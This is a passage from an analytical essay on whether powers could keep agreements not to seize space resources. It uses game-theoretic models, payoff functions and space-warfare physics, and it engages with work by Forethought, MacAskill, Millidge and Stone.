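In some models, more patient players are more likely to fight. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) describes two sides that compete for a prize in every period. They can divide it peacefully, but each must keep paying for arms to maintain its bargaining position. If they fight, they destroy part of that period's prize, but the winner eliminates the loser and no longer needs to arm.

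Suppose the prize is worth 100 per period, each side spends 30 on arms, and fighting destroys 30. If they divide the prize equally, each gets 50 − 30 = 20 per period. If they fight with equal chances of winning, each can expect half of the remaining 70, minus 30 for arms, or 5 in the first period. In every later period, the winner gets the full 100 and neither side spends anything on arms, so each side's expected gain is 50. Fighting therefore leaves each side 15 worse off in the first period and, on average, 30 better off in every later one. It is the better choice if the discount factor δ is above 1/3.

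A trigger strategy cannot prevent the fight, because a side that has lost everything cannot punish the winner. The victims of a grab in space would be better able to punish, since they would still exist and could refuse to cooperate.

*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) gives the general reason for such results. When doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow, the rewards of war can compound. A side that settles peacefully shares what is available now and gives up the chance of a permanent advantage, so war can break out even when both sides fully understand the situation.

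In an earlier model, *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) found that the waste from conflict increases with how much the players value the future, how fast their resources could grow, how much they start with, and how effective conflict is. For powers in space, the potential growth rate would be very high. Defence dominance would make conflict less effective as a way of taking resources from their holders, but it would not stop a power from taking resources that nobody yet held.

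A grab also resembles the war in these models because it requires an investment. Suppose a party that breaks the agreement gets nothing for ten years while it builds its industry, then 0.9 a year. If it keeps the agreement, it gets 0.01 a year for 1,000 years, then 1 a year. It will keep the agreement if it discounts the future by less than about 0.011% a year, because it can wait for the larger payoff. It will also do so if its discount rate is above about 57% a year, because it cares too little about anything ten years away.

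A government prefers to seize resources at any discount rate between the very high and the very low. One that cares mostly about the next few years might therefore be a fairly safe partner, and might become more dangerous if it began planning for the next century. Greater patience would make it safe again only if it came to care almost as much about the next millennium as about the present.

### The fear of moving second

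Even when cooperation is valuable enough to satisfy (1 + k)s ≥ f, a power may break the agreement because it fears that another is about to. Take two very patient powers with k = 1 and equal agreed shares. If both wait, each eventually gets 1. If only one makes a grab, it gets 0.9 and its victim gets 0.1. If both make a grab at the same time, each gets half the resources but loses the other's cooperation, so its payoff is 0.5.

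| | Other power waits | Other power makes a grab |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Make a grab** | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Unlike a player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a power here does better by waiting if the other waits. If the other makes a grab, it does better by making one too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to wait, and also for both to make a grab. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other's help.

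Let p be the probability that the other power waits. Waiting is at least as good as making a grab if

p + 0.1(1 − p) ≥ 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p).

This simplifies to 0.1p ≥ 0.4(1 − p), so p must be at least 0.8. A power that thought its rival was 75% likely to keep its promise would do better to break its own, even though it would prefer that both kept theirs.

*Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* distinguishes two motives for attacking. A predatory incentive is the gain from attacking somebody who would have remained peaceful, while a pre-emptive incentive comes from the fear of being attacked. In this example, the predatory incentive is negative, since a power loses 0.1 by making a grab when its rival would have waited. The pre-emptive incentive is large, since making a grab saves a power 0.4 if its rival is about to make one too. An agreement that only just satisfied (1 + k)s ≥ f would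 remove the predatory incentive but leave the pre-emptive one unchanged.

The more valuable cooperation is, the less certain the powers would have to be of each other. With k at 0.8, they would have to be completely certain. With k at 1.5, a probability of about 53% would be enough, and with k at 4, 20% would be enough. A faster response would also lower the required probability. If the victim of a lone grab could keep 0.3 and the offender got only 0.7, it would fall from 80% to 40% with k still at 1.

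Each power must also consider what the other believes. Suppose power A thinks there is a 10% chance that B intends to make a grab whatever happens. If that were A's only worry, it would wait. But A also thinks that a peaceful B has a 15% chance of misjudging A's intentions and acting out of fear. The probability that B waits is then 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77%, which is too low for A to wait. B may realise that A is reasoning this way and become more afraid itself, so the agreement could collapse even if both powers wanted to keep it.

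Each additional power is another possible cause of alarm. If a power had to be 80% sure that nine others would all wait, and judged each of them independently, it would need to be about 97.5% sure that each one would wait.

So far, the powers have faced a single decision, but a long reflection contains many. Suppose a perfectly patient power is sure that its rival will wait today but fears that the rival will seize the resources later, leaving it with 0.1. If it seizes them first, today, it gets 0.9. Waiting is worthwhile only if the agreement has at least an 8/9 chance (about 89%) of surviving to the end. Over 1,000 years, that requires the chance of collapse to be no higher than about one in 8,500 each year.

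In an ordinary repeated game, the risk that the relationship will end lowers the value of later payoffs whether a player keeps its promise or breaks it. In an agreement not to seize space resources, this risk lowers only the value of waiting, because a power that breaks the agreement can keep what it seized after the agreement collapses. Even a power that valued future gains as much as present ones would therefore have a reason to seize resources early.

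### Which agreements really repeat

Forethought's hope that many agreements could work as iterated prisoner's dilemmas comes from an essay by William MacAskill. His list of possible agreements includes promises not to seize space resources and yearly limits on new chips and power stations. MacAskill also gives a reason to expect cooperation on slowing AI development. If one country sped up, its rival's spies and hackers would probably find out, so the country could not expect to get away with it for long. Industrial growth should be even easier to observe because it visibly changes the physical world.

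The argument works well for power stations, at least while industry grows at roughly its present pace. Once one country has matched the other's overbuilding, the extra power stations remain, but the lead is gone, and both countries can return to the limit. They have lost only a little of the delay they wanted.

Many advantages last longer than a year without being permanent. Suppose a breach brings an extra g in the first year, and a fraction λ of the advantage survives from each year to the next. Punishment costs the offender ℓ in every year after the first. The agreement holds if

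g / (1 − δλ) ≤ δℓ / (1 − δ).

With g at ten times ℓ, the least patience that will do depends on how quickly the others can erode the advantage:

| Advantage remaining from one year to the next | Least δ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.909 |
| 90% | 0.989 |
| 99% | 0.999 |
| 100% | No δ is high enough |

If the advantage shrinks at all over time, a patient enough country will keep its promise. If it never shrinks, the condition becomes g ≤ δℓ, which cannot hold when g is larger than ℓ, however patient the country is. A claim to a well-defended planet or star is an advantage that never shrinks. The other powers could respond by claiming whatever remained, but that would use up the resources they had agreed to leave alone. They could not go back to the agreement the following year, the way two countries could go back to a limit on power stations.

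Quick detection would still help in space, but by reducing the share an offender can seize rather than the time it has to enjoy its gain. If one equal rival responds within a month, a k of 0.03 is enough to deter a grab when industry doubles every year, but k must be at least 0.33 when industry doubles every month. If industry doubles every month and the response takes a year, k must be close to 1.

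MacAskill's argument could therefore apply to the early use of space, when industry there grows slowly and rivals can match one another's moves. It could also stop applying to power stations if AI progressed very fast. The essay acknowledges that such progress might give countries strong incentives to break their commitments in the hope of overtaking a competitor before it found out. If industry could double every month, a country that ignored the limit for a year could expand its industry about 4,000-fold before a rival with annual inspections noticed. The rival could not restore the balance by building a few more power stations the next year.

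## What extra resources are worth to the power that takes them

So far, we have assumed that a power with twice the resources gets twice the payoff. This is true for some goals, but not for many others. A government that wanted only to keep its citizens healthy and comfortable would soon run out of uses for more sunlight, so it would gain little by seizing more.

### A billion times the sunlight

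Let x be a power's resources as a multiple of what it has now. A power is proportional if its payoff is x, logarithmic if its payoff is ln x (the natural logarithm), and satiable if its payoff is x/(1 + x), which is 1/2 at present and approaches 1 as x grows. If the Sun's whole output is at stake, x could rise to roughly 1 billion.

| Type of power | Payoff now (x = 1) | Payoff at x = 10 | Payoff at x = 1 billion | Gain from a billionfold increase |
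|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 10 | 1,000,000,000 | 999,999,999 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 2.3 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Satiable | 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.999999999 | just under 0.5 |

A unit of payoff means something different to each power, so a gain of 20.7 for one is not necessarily larger than a gain of 0.5 for another. It is more useful to compare earlier and later gains for the same power. The logarithmic power gains about 0.69 from every doubling, however much it already has, so the last of the roughly 30 doublings in a billionfold increase is worth as much to it as the first. The first tenfold increase gives the satiable power more than four-fifths of all it could ever gain.

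In the earlier example, two powers have equal agreed shares and one of them could seize 0.9 of the total. Leaving aside any benefit from cooperation, going from its present supply to half of everything would be an enormous improvement for any of these types of power. Taking 0.9 instead would add 80% to the proportional power's gain, but only 3% to the logarithmic power's and about two billionths to the satiable power's.

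### When the shape of the payoff matters

All three powers can have reason to break the agreement, not only the proportional one. If cooperation multiplies resources and the outcomes are certain, a power that hardly discounts the future is choosing between (1 + k)s and f. All three payoffs rise with x, so each power prefers the larger amount. In the earlier example, where k is 0.5, the grab yields 0.9 of the total and cooperation yields 0.75, so all three prefer the grab. The satiable power gains less than a billionth of a unit from it, but has no reason to refuse that gain if nothing else is at stake.

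In practice, something else would probably be at stake. Suppose that instead of multiplying resources, cooperation brings a separate benefit b that sunlight can't provide, such as the good opinion of the other powers or a say in what humanity decides. The power then keeps the agreement if b is at least the difference between its payoffs from 0.9 and from 0.5. For the proportional power, b would have to be worth 400 million times its present resources. For the logarithmic power, b must be at least about 0.59, which is what it would gain today from an 80% increase in its resources. For the satiable power, b need only be about a billionth of a unit, so almost any benefit of this kind would be enough.

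### A grab that might fail

In Forethought's essay on improving the future, MacAskill argues that the country leading in AI would have good selfish reasons to share the benefits, because it would be much better off with 80% of very large benefits than with an 80% chance of all of them and a 20% chance of none.

A proportional power would be indifferent between a certain 80% of the resources and an 80% chance of all of them, because its expected payoff is 0.8 of the maximum either way. A logarithmic power would strongly prefer the certain 80%. Its payoff from having nothing is minus infinity, so it would refuse any gamble with even a tiny chance of that outcome. If failure only leaves it with its present supply, the certain 80% is worth 20.5 and the gamble 16.6. For a satiable power, the figures are almost 1 and about 0.9. Some goals would favour the gamble. If a power's payoff were x², where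 x is its share of the resources, the certain 80% would be worth 0.64 of the maximum and the gamble 0.8.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) expect most actors to be averse to such gambles, with power as well as wealth. They suggest that most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. A proportional power would not share this caution, but it would still dislike waste. If the contest destroyed 5% of the resources, the gamble would be worth only 76% of the original total. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that rivals with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

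The table below shows the minimum chance of success each power would need before attempting a grab. The table assumes that the agreement is certain to hold, that cooperation adds nothing, and that a failed grab leaves the power with its present supply.

| Type of power | Certain 80%, or a chance of everything | Certain half, or a chance of 0.9 | Certain tenth, or a chance of half |
|---|---|---|---|
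| Proportional | 80% | 56% | 20% |
| Logarithmic | 98.9% | 97.1% | 92% |
| Satiable | All but 1 in 2 billion | All but 1 in 560 million | All but 1 in 60 million |

These figures are reassuring only if the agreement is the safer choice. Suppose a power could be certain of seizing a thousandth of the total today. If it waits, it has a 90% chance of getting half and a 10% chance of being shut out with only its present supply. The proportional and logarithmic powers would wait. The satiable power cares more about securing a small amount than about getting a larger one, so it would seize the thousandth, which gives it a payoff of 0.999999, compared with an expected 0.95 from waiting. An agreement that gave every power a small holding at the start would remove this motive.

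Caution also makes it worse to be the victim of a rival's grab. In the earlier stag hunt, with k at 1, a proportional power had to be 80% sure that its rival would wait. A logarithmic power facing the same shares would have to be about 94% sure, because being left with a tenth of the resources would hurt it more than the extra share it would get if both waited would help it. A satiable power would have to be 98.6% sure, but it has only billionths of a unit at stake. If mutual restraint gave it a separate benefit worth a millionth of a unit, it would wait even if it thought there was only a 1% chance that its rival would.

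### The cost of waiting

A power with modest goals may not be content to wait. Diminishing returns make a larger share less valuable to it, but they also make a long period with few resources worse in comparison.

In the earlier example of a 1,000-year reflection, where waiting eventually yields 1 and a grab yields 0.9, a proportional power would wait only if it discounted the future by at most about 0.0105% a year. For a logarithmic power, the limit is about 0.0005%, roughly 20 times stricter, because waiting means giving up about 20.6 units in every year of the reflection to gain only 0.1 extra units in each year afterwards. The satiable power would have to discount the future by practically nothing, because a grab would almost fully satisfy it today.

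Fortunately, a satiable power is also easy to keep content during the wait. If the agreement let it use a millionth of the total, which is 1,000 times its present supply, its payoff would be 0.999 throughout the reflection. A separate benefit from cooperation worth 0.001 a year would then be enough to make it wait, however impatient it was. The same concession would do very little for a proportional power, which would still lack nearly everything it wanted.

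### Which goals powerful actors will have

One reason to expect a power to have modest goals is that people need few resources to live very well. Bostrom and colleagues call values "resource-satiable" if a very rich society could almost fully satisfy them with a small fraction of its wealth. They calculate that if the economy were 50 to 75 times larger, the world could give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year with 5% of its output. Growth of that size takes about six doublings, while a billionfold increase takes 30.

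Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, gives a more extreme example. It imagines an AI that has 100 billion galaxies and mostly wants to make paperclips, but also has a minor goal that other AIs could help it achieve. Bostrom calculates that it would give up a billion galaxies in return for a modest amount of help. Even if only a millionth of this benefited humans, they would have a thousand galaxies. (The formula in the paper actually implies 100 million galaxies for the help and 100 for humans, but even 100 galaxies would be far more than most human goals require.)

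Few actors have only one goal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of space, most of those resources will go to whichever goals have the most slowly diminishing returns. Suppose a power's payoff is x/(1 + x) plus a millionth of x. At present, the second part is negligible, so the power looks satiable, and nobody could tell from its behavior that this will change. Once its resources have grown about a thousandfold, the second part gives it more reason to acquire resources than the first does. Going from 0.5 of the total to 0.9 would then add 400 to its payoff from the second part and less than a billionth from the first.

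This also affects when to negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with such mixed preferences might settle for a modest bargain now, because it would give them most of what they want. If they bargain after becoming very rich, their only unmet desire will be for ever more resources. A period of reflection that postpones the division of space until everyone is rich could therefore make the division harder.

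MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that wealth alone will make powers altruistic, even though altruistic goals could have slowly diminishing returns, since there are always more people to help. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, only around 6% of what they could give without reducing their wealth. This is weak evidence about powers a billion times richer, and it doesn't show whether billionaires' other goals have a ceiling. But selfish goals can lack one. Somebody might want twice as many years of bliss, twice as many blissful copies of themselves, or simply to own more galaxies.

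Other powers might care only about having more than their rivals. They are especially hard to hold to an agreement, because they gain nothing from cooperation that makes everybody richer in the same proportion. Doubling the resources of two equal powers leaves them equal, but seizing resources could leave one with nine times as much as the other. No value of k would deter such a power.

Longer lives could also make the value of extra resources diminish more slowly. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, extra resources may be more valuable in future if they can buy more time rather than entertainment that nobody has time to enjoy. Bostrom and colleagues add that people who expect to live extremely long lives may care much more about the distant future. Longer lives might therefore give people both the patience that a long agreement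 needs and a stronger desire for resources.

Moral conviction can have the same effect, since on some views a world with twice as many happy lives is twice as good. *Superintelligence 25*, from the same reading group, notes that people who hold such a view needn't run out of uses for resources once everyone alive has enough, because they can create more individuals. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that reflection aided by superintelligent AI might lead more people to adopt views on which value has no upper limit. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls proportional preferences "reasonably likely", although it also describes large possible gains from trade between people who hold them. If this is right, some powers with satiable preferences could come to have proportional ones during a long reflection.

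Competition might favour insatiable goals even if nobody changes their mind. The usual historical example is the spread of farming. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains that farmers produced more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so the farmers' numbers grew faster and they could outfight the hunter-gatherers, even though farming was in many ways a worse life. Among future powers, those that wanted more resources later would tend to save more.

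This matters more the longer it continues. Suppose a group begins with 1% of the world's wealth, and its wealth grows by 1% a year relative to everyone else's. It would have about 1.2% after 20 years, but more than 99% after 1,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that patient values may not have time to win if people settle the major questions soon. They also warn that patience is compatible with many goals, including selfish and badly mistaken ones. A long wait gives this kind of selection time to work, unless the agreement also limits competition on Earth.

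These arguments make it risky to assume that all powers will be satiable, though they don't show that most will be insatiable. The assumption is especially risky because a small insatiable goal could stay hidden until a power was rich enough to act on it.

### One insatiable power among satisfied ones

Suppose there are five powers, k is 0.5, and any one of them could seize 90% of the resources. If all five are proportional and very patient, no division can satisfy them all, because each needs an agreed share of 0.9/1.5, or 60%.

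If only one of the five powers values resources in proportion to their amount, the other four can give it 60% of the total and take 10% each. A tenth of the total is still 100 million times what each has now, so the four satiable powers lose only a few billionths of a unit compared with equal shares. Each could gain a similarly tiny amount by seizing more for itself, but almost any separate benefit from cooperation would outweigh that. The agreement can therefore hold with one insatiable power if the others are willing to let it have most of space. It can't hold with two on these terms, because they would need 120% between them.

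The insatiable power could also seize more because the others have modest goals. The earlier estimates of f assumed that rivals would respond by building as fast as they could. If four satisfied rivals each stopped after taking 0.1% of the total, the insatiable power could end up with 99.6% instead of 90%. It would then keep its promise only if its agreed share were at least about 66%.

Such a bargain would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of waiting. To deter the insatiable power, the others would have to guarantee its share before the reflection on how humanity should use space was complete. They would also reward it for wanting more, which would encourage any power with mixed goals to exaggerate how much it wants. The others might struggle to check such a claim.

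Even this bargain assumes that the insatiable power wants resources to use later. In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith describes "locust-like" values, which favour only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. An AI that wanted paperclips could agree with its rivals not to waste galaxies in a race, because every galaxy burned for speed would mean fewer paperclips. A power with locust-like values would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, so its rivals could not appeal to a shared interest in restraint.

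It is unclear how likely anyone is to have such values, or how much advantage they would give. One respondent to Carlsmith's talk guesses that doing nothing about locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%, and adds that serious countermeasures would be necessary if defenders in space could not reliably hold off attackers. A locust would care little about a promise of 60% of space after 1,000 years, because it objects to the delay itself. Refusing to cooperate with a locust after it seized resources would deter it only if the refusal slowed its expansion.

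## What force can still do to a well-defended power

If refusing to cooperate is not enough to deter a power, the others can threaten to take back whatever it seizes. That threat is weak where defence is much easier than attack. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis says defence has the advantage when protecting and holding territory is easier than advancing and taking it. He suggests measuring this by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack.

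### How defence raises the minmax value

Suppose a defender must spend ρ to offset each unit that its attackers spend. An offender holds a share f of all resources, and the other powers devote everything they have, 1 − f, to attacking it. If its payoff is proportional to what it has left after paying for its defence, its minmax value is

f − ρ(1 − f).

If this is negative, the others can overwhelm it. The smaller ρ is, the closer the minmax value is to f, as the condition (1 + k)s ≥ f assumes.

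Nobody knows what ρ would be in space. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future* (2025), Jordan Stone guesses that a star system could defend itself with a fifth of its attacker's effort, perhaps as little as a twentieth. Stone gives reasons but no calculation, and presents the guess as a personal opinion.

| Seized share (f) | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1/5 | ρ = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.895 |
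| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.475 |
| 0.1 | Overwhelmed | Overwhelmed | 0.055 |

*Payoff of an offender under permanent attack by everybody else*

An offender can hold out against everybody else with more than a sixth of all resources if ρ is a fifth, or more than a twenty-first if ρ is a twentieth. War also uses a lot of resources to inflict little punishment. In the example of two powers with equal agreed shares, the victim of a grab could use its whole tenth of the resources for fighting, forever, and reduce the offender's payoff only from 0.9 to 0.88. That would lower the cooperation premium needed to deter the grab from 0.8 to 0.76.

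Defence dominance also protects the powers that keep the agreement, which is the effect that interested Jervis most. States often face a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. A strong defensive advantage largely removes the dilemma, because states can protect themselves without threatening others. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches a similar result with a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both states do best when defence has a large advantage, because attacking is then difficult and a small arsenal is enough to deter it.

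The defender's advantage has to be large, though. A victim with a tenth of all resources faces an offender with nine times as much. If ρ is a fifth, the victim needs 0.18 of all resources to defend itself, nearly twice what it has, but if ρ is a twentieth, it needs only 0.045. The earlier stag hunt, in which the victim kept its tenth, therefore assumed fairly strong defence. If the offender could later take that tenth as well, a lone grab would eventually be worth 1, the same as mutual restraint when k is 1. A power would then wait only if it was completely certain that its rival would wait too.

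Jervis also explains that defence dominance helps an aggressor if it can quickly fortify what it has just taken, but not if good defences require years of peacetime construction. Early in the First World War, Germany occupied part of France and dug in, and Britain and France then found it very hard to push the German army out. Unclaimed resources in space have no defender at first, so an offender need only reach them and finish its defences before anyone arrives to stop it.

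It is also unclear how long defenders would keep an advantage. Forethought points out that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until somebody found a way to overcome them. It suggests that the advantage could become permanent once civilisation had invented every important technology. Until then, the other powers might have a small chance each century of learning how to retake what an offender held, and even that could deter a very patient offender.

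### Lasers and moving targets

Beren Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) analyses a war between two civilisations, one controlling the whole Milky Way and the other the whole of Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Millidge, an AI researcher, assumes that the two are about equally strong, have reached the limits of technology and cannot break the known laws of physics.

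Millidge imagines an attacker combining laser beams from across its galaxy to deliver 10³⁵ watts, about 250 million times the Sun's output, to a spot a few hundred kilometres across. The target would get no warning, because no signal could travel faster than the light. Millidge calculates that the beam would supply enough energy to pull the Earth apart in ten microseconds, but the essay puts the energy needed at 10³² joules, which would take a millisecond to deliver at 10³⁵ watts.

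The size of the spot is a bigger problem. A laser beam spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is roughly

r = 1.22λL/D,

where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the aperture that the beam leaves from. Millidge describes apertures thousands of kilometres across. At a wavelength of one micrometre, a 1,000-kilometre aperture would produce a spot with a radius of about 3 × 10¹⁰ metres, a fifth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To narrow the radius to 300 kilometres, the attacker would need an aperture of about 10¹¹ metres, or two-thirds of that distance. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, makes this its main objection, but it asks for an aperture of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, at least a thousand times more than its own formula requires.

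The wider spot does little to protect a fixed target. Spread over that spot, 10³⁵ watts still delivers about 4 × 10¹³ watts per square metre, nearly 30 billion times the intensity of sunlight at the Earth. Breaking the planet apart would take about six hours instead of a millisecond, but the beam would destroy everything on the side facing it almost at once. Against a Dyson swarm, a wide spot is even an advantage, because it would cover about a quarter of the disc of a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

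A moving target is much safer. The attacker sees where the target was L/c years ago, where c is the speed of light, and the beam takes another L/c years to arrive. If the target unpredictably changes its velocity by v just after the light leaves it, it could be anywhere within a radius of 2Lv/c by the time the beam reaches it. An attacker with total power P that wants to be sure of hitting the target must spread the beam over that whole area, so its intensity falls to

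P / π(2Lv/c)².

| Distance | Age of the attacker's information | Power of the beam | Intensity if v is 1 m/s | Intensity if v is 100 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 10³⁵ W | 1.3 × 10⁶ W/m² | 130 W/m² |
| 10 light years | 20 years | 4 × 10²⁶ W (the Sun's output) | 3.2 × 10⁸ W/m² | 32,000 W/m² |
| Earth to Sun | 17 minutes | 4 × 10²³ W (a thousandth of it) | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ W/m² | 1.3 × 10¹³ W/m² |

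*Intensity of a beam wide enough to be sure of hitting a target that has changed course. Sunlight at the Earth is about 1,360 W/m².*

If a beam is fired from one galaxy to another, a target that changes its velocity by 1 metre per second would still receive nearly a thousand times the intensity of sunlight at the Earth. A change of 100 metres per second reduces the intensity to a tenth of that of sunlight. A target ten light years away would have to change its velocity by about 1.6 kilometres per second to get the same protection from a beam carrying a single star's output. Dodging a beam of this power within the solar system is hopeless.

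Only something that drifts freely through space can use this defence fully. A solar collector can change its orbit, but it has to stay near its star, and the attacker knows where the star will be. Millidge therefore advises a cautious civilisation to extract the hydrogen from its stars and distribute it as fuel among billions of mobile habitats. This would use energy less efficiently than a swarm, and it would slow any very large mind by spreading its parts further apart.

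The output lost by dispersing could itself help to deter a grab. Suppose living in mobile habitats reduces a power's output by a third. An offender with 0.9 of the resources would then get only 0.6 from them, even if nobody attacked. If a power that kept the agreement could trust its neighbours enough to go on using an efficient swarm, the k needed to deter a rival with an equal agreed share would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. But powers that did not trust one another might all disperse, whether they kept the agreement or not, and then dispersal would not deter anybody.

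### Projectiles and invasion fleets

An attacker can overcome out-of-date information about its targets by sending projectiles that steer. Millidge considers projectiles travelling at 90% or 99% of the speed of light, which need no explosives because the collision releases so much energy. They can detect targets as they approach and adjust their course until impact.

Unlike a laser, a projectile gives some warning. If it travels at a fraction v of the speed of light from L light years away, the light from its launch arrives

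L(1/v − 1) years

before it does. At 90% of the speed of light, that is about 280,000 years for a projectile from Andromeda, 13 months for one from ten light years away, and less than a minute for one from as far away as the Sun. The defender may not notice the launch, of course. Millidge thinks the search for incoming projectiles probably favours a defender with sensors spread far beyond its galaxy, but does not consider this certain.

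Once the defender has found a projectile, it only has to push the projectile off course. A laser can do this by burning off some of the surface, and can blind the projectile's sensors at the same time. According to the anonymous critique, however, deflection takes a lot of energy. In its example, a defender needs about 10²⁰ joules to push a billion-kilogram projectile sideways at 25 metres per second, so that it misses a target 100 kilometres wide. But accelerating the same projectile to 90% of the speed of light takes about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much.

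The example is also too generous to the defender because it allows 4,000 seconds for the push, the time the projectile needs to cover its last light-hour. Light from the projectile takes 3,600 of those seconds to reach the defender, and the defender's beam then has to travel out to the projectile. Only about 210 seconds remain, so the push must be about 19 times as strong. Even this would take less than a fifty-thousandth of the energy the attacker used for the launch. An attacker's best hope is to send more projectiles than the defender can deal with in time.

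Invasion fleets are the weakest option in Millidge's analysis, although they are the only one that could seize anything. They have to slow down when they arrive. If they use rockets, they must carry the fuel all the way, and the exhaust points towards the defender for what could be thousands of years. The critique notes that a magnetic sail could slow a ship without fuel by dragging against the thin gas between galaxies, but Millidge had already pointed out that the drag would also make the ship glow. The invaders would then have to build an industry from nothing, within reach of a defender that had owned the territory for millions of years.

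Millidge concludes that an attacker would probably use more resources in such a war than it could gain by winning. Rob Wiblin, who retold the analysis for 80,000 Hours in 2026, further concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first is likely to keep it. Wiblin's account is easier to follow, but it relies on Millidge for the physics and repeats the error about microseconds, so it provides little independent support.

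Both make the result depend on how well the defender has prepared. It has to spread out, build sensors and lasers, hide enough weapons to strike back, and watch for self-replicating probes that slip through. Millidge thinks an inexperienced civilisation that had gathered its industry around its stars could lose most of it in a surprise attack. Gwern Branwen's *Colder wars* (2009) is much gloomier about space warfare in general. It argues that asteroids and other weapons could arrive from any direction, that fortifications would be useless, and that victims might be unable to retaliate or even to identify the attacker. This plausibly describes powers that live mostly on planets, as all of them would at the start of the long reflection, but it doesn't fit the dispersed civilisations Millidge has in mind well.

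Millidge expects wars between neighbouring stars to fall in between, with the two sides much more evenly matched and the defender keeping a small advantage. Stone's estimates of a fifth and a twentieth also concern neighbouring stars, but assume that both sides have Dyson swarms. Stone argues that clouds of debris around a system could absorb the first shots, giving the defender warning to move its collectors. An attacker 100 light years away would have to wait a century after its strike landed to find out whether it had worked, and by then the defender might have rebuilt everything.

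Stone counts a victory as complete only if the attacker can occupy the system and keep it. This makes sense for a war of conquest, but punishment requires less. The other powers could push an offender's payoff below f without gaining a star, if they could keep wrecking its collectors faster than it replaced them.

### Before the defences are ready

An offender that has just broken the agreement has none of these defences, and the other powers' best chance to use force comes during the first months or years.

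A grab from the Earth begins at a launch site. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) observes that launch sites are very hard to hide and easy to sabotage. If a launch succeeds, the other powers can send their own spacecraft. These only have to stop or delay the offender's industry, so they don't need to be able to found one.

The offender might try to keep the others on the ground by filling low orbits with debris after it has left. According to the formula in Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, about 60,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized fragments would give an unshielded rocket ten expected collisions on its way out, leaving it about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through. That is roughly 30 times the payload that all rockets carried to orbit in 2024. (The essay puts the figure at 6,000 tonnes, a tenth of what its formula implies.) The estimate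 assumes that every collision destroys the rocket, and Forethought expects better shielding to make such a blockade very hard to maintain. Debris sent from the Moon would need about three to six months to settle into low orbits, which would give the others time to attack the offender's base there. The essay's conclusion is more cautious about other methods. Militaries very likely already study how to stop missiles while their engines are still burning, and a power that had reached space first might use similar techniques against its rivals' rockets.

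Spacecraft are also vulnerable in transit. Stone points out that a rival with enough equipment near the Sun could block the laser beam that pushes a probe. If the probe also needed the beam to slow down, it would fly past its destination. Probes that carry their own fuel avoid this weakness but are much heavier.

The next opportunity to use force comes when the offender starts building a swarm. Suppose the other powers have a laser that can deliver a trillion watts to the swarm, about as much as a thousand large nuclear reactors produce. If it takes 40 million joules to destroy a square metre of collector, roughly enough to vaporise four kilograms of material, the laser can destroy about 2,160 square kilometres a day. It would destroy a swarm of 1,000 square kilometres in about half a day.

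The offender keeps building, however. If its swarm has area A and grows at a rate g, while the laser destroys an area K each day, the swarm shrinks only as long as

A < K/g.

Above that size, new collectors appear faster than the laser can remove them.

| Doubling time | Size at which the swarm outgrows the laser | Time to reach it from 1 km² |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.1 million km² | 20 years |
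| Six months | 570,000 km² | 9.6 years |
| One month | 95,000 km² | 16.5 months |

A laser ten times as powerful would extend these times by only 3.3 doublings, or a little over three months in the fastest case. The offender could also shoot back. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, about 330 square kilometres of collectors would supply a trillion watts. The swarm would reach that size after eight or nine doublings, and the other powers would be wise to act before then.

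If a power launches a probe to seize another star, a rival that launches an equally fast one a year later cannot overtake it but can arrive a year after it. Stone expects battles between spacecraft in a newly reached system to be "very offense dominant", since the first arrivals will have no debris clouds or other sophisticated defences, and guesses that this stage might last about 20 years. If so, a one-year head start would not secure even the nearest stars, because rivals could fight for them on almost equal terms. But the rivals would need to send something to every system the offender had targeted, and faster industry would shorten the 20 years. The fighting might also damage the systems, or leave them in the winner's hands instead of unclaimed.

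The minmax value of a power that breaks the agreement therefore depends on when the others respond. If they stop it at the launch site, it is left with what it had on the Earth, or less. If they respond after it has spread out and built its defences, it keeps nearly the whole of f. Let q be the probability that they act in time, and suppose a failed grab leaves the offender with almost nothing. A very patient, proportional power will then keep the agreement if

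(1 + k)s ≥ (1 − q)f.

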